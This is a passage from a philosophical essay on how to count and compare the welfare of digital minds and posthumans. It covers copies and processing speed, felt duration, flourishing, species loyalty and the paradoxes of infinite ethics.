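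Parfit's view is useful for adding up welfare. Suppose a digital mind lives for 40 years, splits into two that lead separate lives for 30 years each, and then merges into one that lives for another 10. That makes 40 + 30 + 30 + 10 = 110 years of experience. The total is the same whether we count one person, two or four, but the average would be 110, 55 or 27.5 years per person. People who care about averages, or about equality between whole lives, therefore need to settle questions of identity.

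Partial merging makes welfare harder to add up than complete merging does. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats every running instance of an AI system as a separate subject, but allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. The runs in the billion-run machine can merge their memories, so an observer could not work out how many subjects to count from this rule alone.

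### Does an hour last longer for a faster mind?

Each run also thinks 1,000 times faster than a human. An hour of its pleasure might count as one hour or as nearly six weeks. Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) raises the general question with two cases. One person is in pain for five minutes. Another has the same pain for ten minutes, but time seems to them to pass twice as fast. Is the ten-minute pain worse?

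Subjective time seems the natural measure, because we expect to assess a being's welfare from its own point of view. Carl Shulman and Bostrom rely on this idea when they argue that digital minds could have most of the welfare in the future, since circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons. Time drags when we are in pain, so the idea might also explain why an intense pain seems to outweigh an equally intense pleasure that lasts just as long by the clock.

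In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues that subjective time doesn't matter in itself on any account of it we know of. He first sets aside beliefs about how long an experience lasts, since someone who is in pain for six minutes and always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective time matters, it must be part of the experience itself, which he calls felt duration. But a digital mind running at its usual speed would presumably not feel that time was passing slowly, any more than a hummingbird does. To compare such minds with ours, Mogensen looks for whatever changes in a human mind when time seems to slow down and asks whether other minds normally have more or less of it.

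Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think that time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Faster thought may well explain the feeling, but Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster relative to the outside world. Racing thoughts might make a pain more intense, for example by making the sufferer expect the worst, but that is a difference in intensity, not duration. There may also be no common unit for the amount of thought in very different minds. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

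Carla Merino-Rajme has a different theory, based on a nineteenth-century idea. She thinks experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Some evidence for frames comes from wheels that seem to turn backwards. This can happen in films because the camera samples the wheels' motion at intervals, but people sometimes also see it with their own eyes in steady light.

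Perhaps a pain that fills more frames is worse because frames are the units that make up pain. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and that counting frames gives absurd results for it. If an unbroken stretch of experience counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

He considers two further explanations:

- *Faster frames reveal brief peaks of pain that slower ones average out.* Suppose the badness of pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates equally between 2 and 8 has an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34, while a steady pain of 5 has a badness of 25. But a mind with faster frames would have no extra peaks to feel if the pain never varied.
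- *Frames are flashes of experience with unconscious gaps between them.* A mind with faster frames could then spend more of each minute in pain. If a flash normally lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, closing the gaps entirely makes the pain 1 + y/x times as bad. For a factor of 1,000, we would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more time by the clock, so clock time would still be the right measure.

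Many people are more impressed by a thought experiment in which tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. A computer later reproduces her whole life, in less than an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems they must all contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

Mogensen asks what it means for two runs to "feel the same". To compare them, we have to decide which moments correspond. Matching moments by the clock makes the runs very different, because the fast Simone dies before the slow one can walk, while matching them by stage of life assumes that the clock doesn't matter. If two experiences feel the same whenever their moments can be paired in some way that the subject could not tell the paired moments apart, then experiences that feel the same can differ in value. Suppose one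 mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels the same pain for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the indistinguishable moment 2t of the longer one, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

Someone could argue instead that every run carries out the same computation, and that computations, described abstractly, have no speed. Mogensen thinks this abstract description is incomplete, because conscious experience takes time.

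Jason Schukraft takes the opposite view in Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time*. He argues that a being's rate of experience determines how many subjective moments of pain an event produces, and he gives a 70% chance that species differ in this rate in ways that matter morally. Mogensen thinks 10–30% is more plausible in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, an informal summary of his paper. Schukraft argues by analogy that an electric shock matters because of how intense it feels, not how strong the current is, so we should likewise judge the duration of pain by how long it feels. Mogensen replies that when a hand touches a hot stove, only the duration of the burning sensation matters, not the duration of the contact, but we can still time the sensation with a clock.

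A reader of the summary raised a stronger objection. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the pauses between steps but does not slow the signals inside the processor. If Simone feels nothing during the pauses, her slow run contains no more experience than her fast one, even when measured by an outside clock. But if each experience lasts until the next step, as an image stays on a screen until the screen refreshes, the slow run does contain more.

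If Mogensen is right, a simulated century of torture that took one minute to run would be no worse than one minute of equally intense torture. Some people will find that harder to believe than the claim that felt duration matters, even if they can't say what felt duration is. Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge and admits there might be a better theory. He also warns that felt duration may not be a single thing. Whatever makes time feel slower in a car crash does not seem to help people see rapid changes. A pied flycatcher, however, can detect a light flickering at up to 146 times a second, compared with about 60 for us. If these are separate kinds of speed, a digital mind could be a thousand times faster than us in one and no faster in the other, and there might be no single number to multiply its pleasures by.

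### One year of the machine

Suppose the billion runs remain identical for one calendar year, and that their lives are as pleasant as a typical human life. How many person-years of welfare the machine produces depends on whether identical runs count separately and whether speed counts:

| | Speed does not count | Speed counts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs count once | 1 | 1,000 |
| Every run counts | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

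Ten billion people living equally pleasant lives would produce 10 billion person-years in the same time. The machine produces more welfare than they do only if both the number of runs and their speed count.

If one of the four answers is correct and we give each the same probability, the machine has an expected value of about 250 billion person-years, or 25 times that of the human population. Nearly all of that value comes from the largest number in the table. If it is indeterminate which answer is correct, neither the machine nor the human population is determinately better. Making every run happier would still be an improvement under all four answers.

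### Comparing different kinds of mind

The table assumes that a year of a run's life can be as good as a year of ours. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts for forecasts that need a common scale for comparing such lives. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They recruited participants largely through research groups and professional networks, and warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

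The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and covered only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Respondents then assumed that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how long digital minds would take to match the combined welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding answers of "never".

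Some of these numbers could change greatly depending on the choices in the table. If speed counts, a billion digital minds that run 1,000 times faster than ours might match a trillion humans. Most respondents did not expect digital minds to reach that level until several years after they had matched a billion humans. Caviola and Saad considered giving respondents a rule for counting minds but could not find a suitable one, and judged that most answers would not depend on it much. One respondent thought it plausible that language models already had experiences, spread in small amounts over so many separate moments that the total capacity might already be large.

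Some respondents also questioned whether we can compare human and digital welfare even roughly, and whether it is legitimate to add up individual capacities at all. A being's capacity for welfare presumably depends on how good or bad its life could be, but we would have to stipulate which possible circumstances to include. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that "1,000 times" had any meaning.

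We may be unable to add up welfare across minds, partly because their choices do not show how strong their pleasures are. If we can predict every choice and gamble a digital mind makes by scoring its states from −10 to 10, we can predict them just as well by scoring the same states from −10,000 to 10,000. With other humans, we assume that someone with similar nerves and a similar scream is in similar pain, but a digital mind may not resemble us in these ways. Giving all minds the same range would rule out by definition both Nozick's Utility Monster, which gains far more welfare than others from the same resources, and a mind that could barely feel anything. Measuring welfare by the amount of computation would make an inefficient program appear to feel more than an efficient one that did the same things.

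Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids part of this difficulty by counting a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits, whether or not it is conscious. The traits are stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in open-ended environments, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. On this definition, Shiller estimates there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude.

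Shiller distinguishes four things that such an estimate could measure: the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work, the amount of welfare, and the effect on society. Individuals are hard to count when a developer can clone or fork a system, so Shiller mostly counts the roles they fill. One model that provides virtual friends for a hundred people would count as a hundred minds. Some of the analysis also scores each system from 1 to 3 on every trait and squares the total, so a system with 10 points counts for about twice as much as one with 7, rather than 1.4 times as much. These choices are sensible for predicting how widely people will use such systems, but they don't show that a system with 10 points has twice the welfare of one with 7.

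### Does twice as much welfare make a future twice as good?

Even if we knew how much welfare each being had, we would still have to decide how the value of a future grows with its population. A universe with 135 copies of the Earth might be 135 times better than a universe with one, 11.6 times better (the square root of 135), or no better at all.

How we value additional copies affects how much we should risk. Suppose we can keep one Earth for certain, or take a gamble that gives us 135 Earths if it succeeds and none if it fails. If value grows in proportion to the number of Earths, the gamble is worth taking whenever its chance of success is above about 0.7%. If value grows with the square root of that number, the chance must be above 8.6%. If copies add nothing, the gamble is never worth taking.

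The square-root rule awkwardly makes the importance of saving a planet depend on how many others exist elsewhere. Adding a 135th Earth to 134 others increases the total by only 0.04, so its people count for about a twenty-third as much as they would if theirs were the only Earth. Bostrom found a similar feature of Unification odd. Simple addition avoids this dependence but leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. No rule of this kind applies directly if the number of Earths is infinite.

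### What a convention could settle

We can answer some of these questions by agreement. Courts will need a way to count AI agents when one of them causes damage, and *How to Count AIs* considers counting them by model, by instance or by shared goals. A court could use one rule for liability and a forecaster another for market size, and neither would be wrong about minds. We could also agree on how many people a life that splits and merges contains, provided we care only about total welfare.

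We could not settle by agreement alone whether copies count, whether speed counts, how digital pleasures compare with ours, or how value grows with numbers. Switching from miles to kilometres doesn't change which of two roads is longer, but deciding to count every run of a mind can change which of two futures is better. If the facts leave these questions open, we may still have to choose, but that would be a moral choice about how much weight to give someone's possible pain.

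Any rule we adopted would also change what people had reason to do. If every run counted in full, the most efficient way to increase the total would be to find the happy mind that is easiest to run and, as Kent warns, run it everywhere. If extra copies counted for nothing, anyone who had already created one suffering mind could run it a billion times without making the total worse.

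## Does flourishing make sense for beings that are no longer human?

Suppose a galaxy is filled with copies of whichever happy mind needs the fewest resources to run. An Aristotelian would first ask whether that mind is living well as the kind of thing it is. The answer doesn't depend on how many copies there are or how fast they run, but we can find it only if the mind belongs to some kind and we know what members of that kind characteristically do.

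### Good as a member of a kind

The best-known modern version of this idea is in Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot built on work by Michael Thompson, who studied sentences such as "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This is not a statistic, since most mayflies die too early to breed. It belongs to a description of the mayfly's way of life. Once we have such a description for a kind, we can judge an individual:

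1. Members of the kind characteristically do a certain thing.
2. Doing it plays a part in the life of that kind, for example in getting food or raising young.
3. This individual belongs to the kind but does not do it.
4. So this individual is defective in that respect.

A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective, and so is an owl that cannot see in the dark. The second premise excludes features that do nothing for the animal, so if the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a tit without one has no defect. Foot thought moral judgments have the same structure. Human beings need to rely on each other's promises, so something is wrong with a person who breaks promises lightly.

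What an event is can also depend on the kind of being it happens to. In Thompson's example, cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but part of growth or healing in a human being. Copying a digital mind might likewise be reproduction, growth, or a precaution against loss. We can tell what cell division is in an amoeba by looking at how amoebas live, but the first digital minds would have no established way of life to look at.

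The same theory of flourishing can give opposite verdicts on human descendants, depending on whether we judge them as human beings or as a new kind. Suppose engineers alter embryos so that the children never form an attachment that lasts more than a year. As human beings, they lack something that human life depends on, but as the first members of a new kind, they may have no defect. If the change happened over fifty generations, each a little more detached than the last, there might be no first generation to which the new standard applied. It would then be indeterminate whether the people in the middle were flourishing.

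A designer could also exploit the standard. The mind that wants only to keep one bit of its memory at zero does very well by it if doing so is the characteristic activity of its kind. Foot's defenders can reply that only living things have natural standards, and that we judge artefacts, such as knives, by their usefulness to us. On that view, however, a digital mind built from scratch could not flourish, however much it learned and however many friends it had.

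Even when the kinds are clear, we may be unable to compare them. A vet can tell whether a lion is doing well as a lion and whether a wildebeest is doing well as a wildebeest, but has no third standard for judging which it is better to be. Asking which animal comes closer to its own ideal does not help, because the ideals are different, just as second place in a sprint cannot be compared with fifth place in a chess tournament. And if closeness to the ideal were all that mattered, a planet of thriving bacteria would be as good as a planet of thriving people.

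So we could perhaps learn whether posthumans were doing well as posthumans, but a longtermist choosing between a human future and a posthuman one needs to know more than that.

### Could posthuman capacities be good for us?

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He uses "posthuman" more broadly than usual, to mean a being with at least one central capacity, such as health, intellect or emotion, far beyond what any human can now reach without new technology. Someone who stayed healthy for 500 years would qualify, though she might otherwise be much like us.

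Bostrom's main evidence comes from small improvements. People pay a great deal for extra years of health. An extra $100 means less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but people with great intellectual or musical ability do not seem to value further ability less than others do. If the people who have a capacity are the best judges of its value, this suggests that having more of it is better, and it would be surprising if the benefit stopped exactly at the limit of the human range. Bostrom admits that gifted people may have wanted their ability unusually strongly to begin with, and that agreement among the best available judges would not prove them right.

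This is a good argument for the first few steps. But all the judges have lived human lives, and they know only that more musical ability is good in a life like theirs. For stranger lives, Bostrom relies on an analogy. In it, a tribe has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and it is reasonable to suppose that so large an area contains great riches. The range of possible posthuman lives is likewise far larger than the range of human ones, so it probably contains some of great value.

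The larger range presumably contains terrible lives too, and Bostrom does not claim that every posthuman life would be good. His argument therefore gives us a reason to explore, but it does not help us rank particular futures. The analogy also depends on the tribe already knowing what riches are. Timber is useful on both sides of the ridge, but it is disputed whether our standards apply to posthuman lives.

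Bostrom discusses the Aristotelian objection that becoming something else would not be good for a human being, just as growing into a rhododendron would not be good for a clover. He answers that a clover has interests only in the metaphorical sense in which a clock "needs" winding. People literally have interests because they care about things, and a person may care about becoming posthuman. Our need for sleep gives us a reason to sleep, but no reason to remain creatures who need it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a person's species fixes their good. However, it replaces flourishing with something close to the preference view, so it has the same problem with designed desires.

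He also points out that if the characteristic human activity is reasoning, as many Aristotelians hold, a posthuman with a better mind could do it better than we can. The relevant kind would then be rational beings, so humans and posthumans would share a standard of flourishing. This argument works only if reasoning can be separated from the rest of human life. Foot's case for keeping promises depends on human beings needing each other's help. A mind that needed nobody's help might reason brilliantly but still have no use for most of what we count as living well.

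Bostrom's comparison with growing up is less convincing. An adult has lost much of what she was as a baby, yet nobody thinks it was bad for her to grow up. He says that if we normally developed into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune. That is probably true, but an Aristotelian would predict it too. Never becoming a frog is a failure for a tadpole but not for a fish. If what counts as a misfortune depends on how a being normally develops, then how humans actually develop still matters.

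### Agar's reply

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, explains that radical enhancement would take us dramatically beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed, or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who was born in 1875 and died in 1997. Agar's argument depends on what he calls species relativism, the view that something which members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), an early commentary on his book *Humanity's End*, reconstructs the reasoning:

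1. Human beings should promote or honour their own values, and should not pursue policies that fail to do so.
2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings of another species.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of life lack value for human beings.
5. So we should not pursue it.

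The step from "may" to "should not" needs a precautionary principle, and according to the commentary, Agar does not make his precise enough. As Neil Manson has argued, such a principle is only a template until someone specifies which harms count, how much evidence we need, and how we should respond. Another question in the commentary is why we should not change perspective if posthuman life lacks value only from a human one. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely than boundaries between cultures to matter morally.

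Agar writes in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", and he thinks the same of being a chimpanzee. He still thinks it would be imprudent for him to become either, given what he values. According to Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Agar holds that radical enhancement would alienate us from our current sources of value, and that we should avoid this even if the new sources were objectively better.

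*Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of Agar's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes his example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims keep all their memories but take on the aliens' values. Presumably they would tell us afterwards that they were glad it had happened, but this would not reassure someone who was trying to stay awake to avoid it.

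Blackford agrees that no values have authority over us regardless of what we care about, but doubts that human beings share enough values for Agar's purposes. Nearly everyone cares about their children and the safety of their community, but beyond such things people differ a great deal. Many resent human limits and would gladly exchange them for something else, so a person can value things as a human being without valuing being human.

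Biology also gives Agar's case little support. He defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another. People who lived for a thousand years might still be able to have children with everyone else, and so remain *Homo sapiens*. Yet Agar's main worries about long life, such as a greater fear of death and weaker ties to the people we now love, would apply to them just as much.

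Agar's argument is of limited help in comparing whole futures, even if he is right about his own choice. He concedes that children born into a posthuman society would not face the problem of losing the values they started with, and most beings in a posthuman future would be like those children. We could still have reason to avoid or to welcome a future in which nobody is alienated, and an argument about what is prudent for Agar cannot settle which.

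### Criticising human nature from the inside

Allen Buchanan argues that we judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad. We regret our tendency to violence and the way our bodies decay. We therefore already seem to have a standard that is, in words Blackford quotes, "somewhat independent of our concept of human nature". If so, we might be able to say how well a posthuman's life was going without first asking what was normal for its kind.

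The word "somewhat" is important because, as Blackford suggests, the standard may itself be part of our nature. He notes that Buchanan does not explain where it comes from. A man who wishes he were slower to anger usually wishes it for the sake of his marriage or his children. He is criticising one part of human nature from the point of view of another. This shows that we can criticise human nature, but not that the criticism would make sense for a being with no anger, marriage or children. If our standards apply only to beings with concerns like these, Holm was right, in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, to be pessimistic about judging posthuman futures.

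Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about indeterminate obligations) thought we do not need a standard from outside human life. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reconstructs and defends the argument of Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice":

1. There is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters. Things matter to someone.
2. Human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, and "it's a human being" works as a reason without further support.
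3. Critics want to replace it with properties such as sentience, rationality or moral agency.
4. If those properties count because we care about them, the critics are no better placed than we are, because we care about human beings too.
5. If those properties are simply better in themselves, the critics have brought back the cosmic point of view.

Williams tested this with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that they would improve the universe by removing our prejudices, or by removing us. He thought we could intelligibly resist out of loyalty to our species, as a people might resist absorption by a more powerful neighbour. Someone who trusted only impartial criteria might have to join the aliens. If we replace the aliens with posthumans, Williams's view allows us to prefer a human future without first proving it better by a neutral measure.

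Julian Savulescu objects that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we care. He also asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, so he concludes that species membership does not matter to us. Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, not a biological classification, and that the everyday idea would include our silicon neighbours.

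Grau seems right about the neighbours, but his reply makes the human point of view less definite. If they are human, it is unclear whether someone's uploaded grandmother is too, or the being she becomes after merging with two friends. Everyday usage doesn't settle this, because such cases have never come up. "Human being" has open texture, just as "welfare" does, and loyalty to human beings can't guide us where it is unsettled who counts as one.

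Posthumans would also have as much right to be loyal to their own kind as we have to be loyal to ours. A longtermist who accepts Williams's view can still compare futures by asking which she would rather bring about, given what human beings care about. But she can no longer present the result as an impartial total in which a hundred trillion future people outweigh us.

Her human point of view need not be narrow. Williams thought that humans were already disposed to sympathize with other animals, so the suffering of posthumans could matter from our point of view.

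### The posthuman impasse

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, tries to define posthumans without relying on any account of human nature. He uses the term Wide Human for the system made up of people and their languages, cities, domestic animals and machines. Even a toothbrush is part of this system, because it depends on the system and contributes to it. A wide descendant is anything that a part of the system produces by a technical process, or that another wide descendant produces. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if technical change has enabled it to function and reproduce outside the system, or if it descends from something that technical change enabled to do so.

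This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like, and they need not be better than us at anything we can name. Roden imagines descendants who share a rich form of thought without language. They might eventually lose the ability to have beliefs and desires that a sentence could express, and a preference theorist would then have trouble finding any preferences to count.

He also considers a swarm of small processors whose experience does not seem to belong to anyone. The swarm could not experience itself as having a life that goes well or badly. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, adds that ideas such as autonomy and responsibility would not apply to the swarm, so the value liberals place on freedom would make no sense for it.

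We seem obliged to assess posthumans but may be unable to, a problem Roden calls the posthuman impasse. Ignoring posthumans would be irresponsible, because our own technology might create them and the stakes for us could be enormous. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents trade too quickly for conscious beings to keep up, and they grind inhabited planets into more productive material. A novelist can stipulate that such a world is dreadful, but Roden says that if we met it in reality, we could not simply assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than one of humans without posthumans.

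In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden responds to this problem by arguing first that posthumans would not be incomprehensible in principle. That would require a fixed limit to human understanding, and he thinks there is no human essence to fix one. The technology that made posthumans might also make intermediaries who could think in both human and posthuman ways. Second, he argues that the morally important features of posthumans would emerge only during the process that creates them, so nobody could work them out beforehand. We can therefore assess posthumans only after some exist, and if we have a duty to assess them, we have a reason to make them or become them. Roden prefers becoming them, because people who take part may be able to shape the result.

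An obvious objection is that the experiment might go very badly. Roden replies that a precautionary principle strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-run effects would forbid nearly every decision, including the decision to give a technology up. He thinks a more reasonable principle would require some evidence of danger, and that this evidence will appear only when disconnection is close. But a review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes from the same point that we will probably identify the dangerous technologies too late, and may not notice a disconnection until it has happened.

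Whether it makes sense to find out by trying depends on whether we can go back. Suppose a good posthuman future would be worth 100 units more than remaining human, a bad one would be worth 100 units less, and the chance of a good one is 45%. If we could undo a bad result without any loss, trying would have an expected value of 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × 0 = 45. If we could not undo it, the expected value would be 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10. Roden defines posthumans by their ability to manage without us, so they are about the least reversible thing we could create. Undoing the experiment might also mean destroying beings with a claim to live.

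Roden's solution has a deeper problem. Watching posthumans would teach us facts about them, but it would not give us a standard for comparing a good posthuman life with a good human one, just as years on the savannah would not tell the vet whether it is better to be a lion. Intermediaries who understood both kinds of life might prefer one of them, but we could not trust their preference any more than that of the designed adviser who remembers being human. Roden's method might therefore remove our ignorance about posthumans and still leave the comparison as indeterminate as before.

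### Choosing what we cannot imagine

L. A. Paul discusses a smaller version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us things that only they can teach, and also change what we care about. Having a first child is an ordinary example. Paul's fanciful one is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful but that you cannot understand it until you try. If choosing rationally means comparing what each life would be like for you, you cannot choose rationally, because you do not know what life as a vampire is like. Your friends' satisfaction is little help in deciding, since becoming vampires may have changed what they care about.

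Paul suggests that we can choose such a life to discover what it is like. That may be a good enough reason for someone curious about life as a vampire, but it is a poor reason to choose a future for billions of beings who do not exist yet. They will never have lived a human life, so they will not discover anything by comparison with it.

But a longtermist's choice is easier than the would-be vampire's in one respect. She only has to know whether a life would be good for whoever lives it, not what it would be like for her. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, observes that a person can sensibly agree to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because it is safe, it will probably be fun, and they like flying. These reasons describe the activity in terms of things the person already values.

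Vaccari thinks such reasons do not extend to remote posthumans, because we can call one state better than another only if we can imagine some continuity between them, and unknowns cannot be reasons. Bostrom himself says that we can make out only the forms of posthumanity nearest to us. *Transhumanist Values* compares us to chimpanzees, who cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy. The comparison is a good reason for humility, but it also suggests that we are in no position to recommend a posthuman life we cannot understand, just as a chimpanzee could not recommend a human one.

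People who look forward to the singularity, the runaway growth in intelligence that Vinge predicted, face a dilemma. If what lies beyond it is too strange for us to understand, they have no basis for saying that it will be good. If they understand it well enough to recommend it, our concepts apply to it, and critics can dispute the recommendation. People who are sure it will be horrible face the same dilemma. The second option is better for both sides, because a partial understanding may be enough to judge a future. For example, someone can know that a future will contain no torture without knowing what its inhabitants do all day.

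Blackford thinks we can only choose by our current desires and values. Those values include some openness to change. A student who goes to university, for example, expects to come back with different tastes and does not see this as a threat. Blackford doubts that our openness extends to radical enhancement, so he favours gradual change.

Gradual change lets people stop if something goes wrong, but only if they still recognise it as wrong. As people's attachments grow shorter, each generation might approve of the next small change. The people at the end would then not regret a result that nobody at the start would have chosen.

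### What carries over without imagination

Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, and the review of *Posthuman Life* compares posthumans to Nagel's bats. Yet we can judge a good deal about how well a bat is doing. We can tell that a bat starving on a cave floor with a torn wing is doing badly without imagining what sonar is like. We only need to know roughly what the animal is trying to do, that it is failing, and that it is probably in pain.

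The judgment that agony is bad applies to even more kinds of beings, because we can make it without knowing what is normal for them. Nothing counts as agony unless it feels terrible to whoever has it. Agar allows that different species may share experiences such as pain, and Savulescu insists that the badness of pain gives us reasons, so people who disagree about almost everything else here can agree that agony is bad.

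The same feature limits when we can apply the judgment. If a state must feel terrible to count as agony, we have to find out how it feels before we can call it agony. Bostrom mentions minds that might use degrees of pleasure to guide their behavior, as we use pleasure and pain. Such a mind might go from mild bliss to greater bliss as it pulled away from a flame. An observer who took its flinching for a sign of pain would be wrong about how it felt, but not about whether pain is bad.

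Suppose we get past that difficulty and can tell, for humans and posthumans alike, whether a population is thriving or wretched. "Wretched" here means that its members suffer badly and have nothing to make up for it. Suppose also that the populations are equal in size. Comparing the two kinds then gives these results:

| | Thriving posthumans | Wretched posthumans |
|---|---|---|
| Thriving humans | Not settled | Humans better |
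| Wretched humans | Posthumans better | Not settled |

Within each kind, thriving is also better than being wretched. So we can settle four of the six possible comparisons between these populations without imagining posthuman life from the inside or using a common scale. We can settle a fifth, between the two wretched populations, if one is in agony and the other is merely miserable. Bostrom and Agar disagree about the remaining comparison, between thriving humans and thriving posthumans, and certainty that agony is bad does not help settle it.

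Roden's swarm does not fit anywhere in the table. Calling a population wretched assumes that its members suffer, but the swarm's experience may not belong to anyone. If something like pain occurred in the swarm, someone who counts painful experiences wherever they occur could still call it bad, but the pain would not reduce anyone's welfare.

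## Do infinite or physically extreme futures break the arithmetic of value?

Roden's swarm is hard to evaluate because we do not understand what its experience would be like. A vast population of ordinary people seemed easier because we can judge one life and use arithmetic to evaluate the whole population. That arithmetic can fail if the population is infinite, even when each life is easy to judge.

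### Where infinities might come from

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, reviews the physical evidence that the universe contains infinitely many people. In standard cosmology, a flat universe is infinite unless space joins up with itself in some unusual way, and satellite measurements suggest that the part we can observe is flat. The theory of inflation, which explains why opposite sides of the sky look so alike, holds that the early universe briefly expanded at an exponential rate. In many versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing "pocket" universes, infinitely many of them suitable for life.

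The evidence is much weaker that our actions could affect infinitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that no signal travels faster than light and that the universe seems to be running down towards a "heat death", after which life as we know it could not continue. That leaves only finite room for our influence. They consider three ways in which the room might be infinite after all:

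- *Endless duration.* On some versions of the leading cosmological model, the universe lasts for ever, and random fluctuations occasionally assemble a working brain or even a galaxy. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this comes closest to following from established physics. However, we may have reason to reject those versions precisely because they predict infinitely many such "Boltzmann brains".
- *New universes.* On some speculative theories, events in one universe affect others, and our descendants might learn to create universes deliberately.
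- *Infinite computation.* A few physicists have suggested that a civilisation could complete infinitely many computations before the heat death, and so perhaps simulate infinitely many minds.

The last two are guesses, but we cannot give them a probability of zero. Even a tiny chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite or undefined.

### Two worlds with the same total

Suppose the same people exist in worlds A and B, one at each location in an endless row. In A everyone has a welfare of 1. In B every second person has a welfare of 1 and the others have 0.

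| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | ∞ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … | ∞ |

A is surely better, but the totals are equal. Bostrom (2016) describes a more alarming consequence in *Infinite ethics*. If the world already contains infinite value, ending a famine adds only a finite amount and leaves the total unchanged. If the world contains both infinite happiness and infinite suffering, the total is undefined.

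We can repair both cases by subtracting one world's values from the other's before adding. A minus B is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which sums to positive infinity in any order, so A is better. Ending the famine changes a finite number of lives, and everyone else cancels out. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that almost every theory of infinite value accepts this method. It works because we could already see that A was better than B. So far, the problem is with totals, not with the idea that one world can be better than another.

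### Pareto against anonymity

We preferred A because of the Pareto principle, which holds that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Another attractive principle, anonymity, holds that rearranging who has which level of welfare makes a world neither better nor worse. In finite populations the two never conflict, and ranking worlds by total welfare satisfies both.

Askell shows how they clash in an infinite population, adapting an example from Hamkins and Montero. Each person's name is an integer, and at first everyone's welfare equals their name. Then everyone gains one unit of welfare.

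| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| After | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone is better off in the second world, so by Pareto it is better. But exactly one person has each level in both worlds, so the second is also just the first with every level moved one place along the row. By anonymity, then, the worlds are equally good. This conflict resembles the one between the two tests of size for infinite collections, where anonymity corresponds to pairing off.

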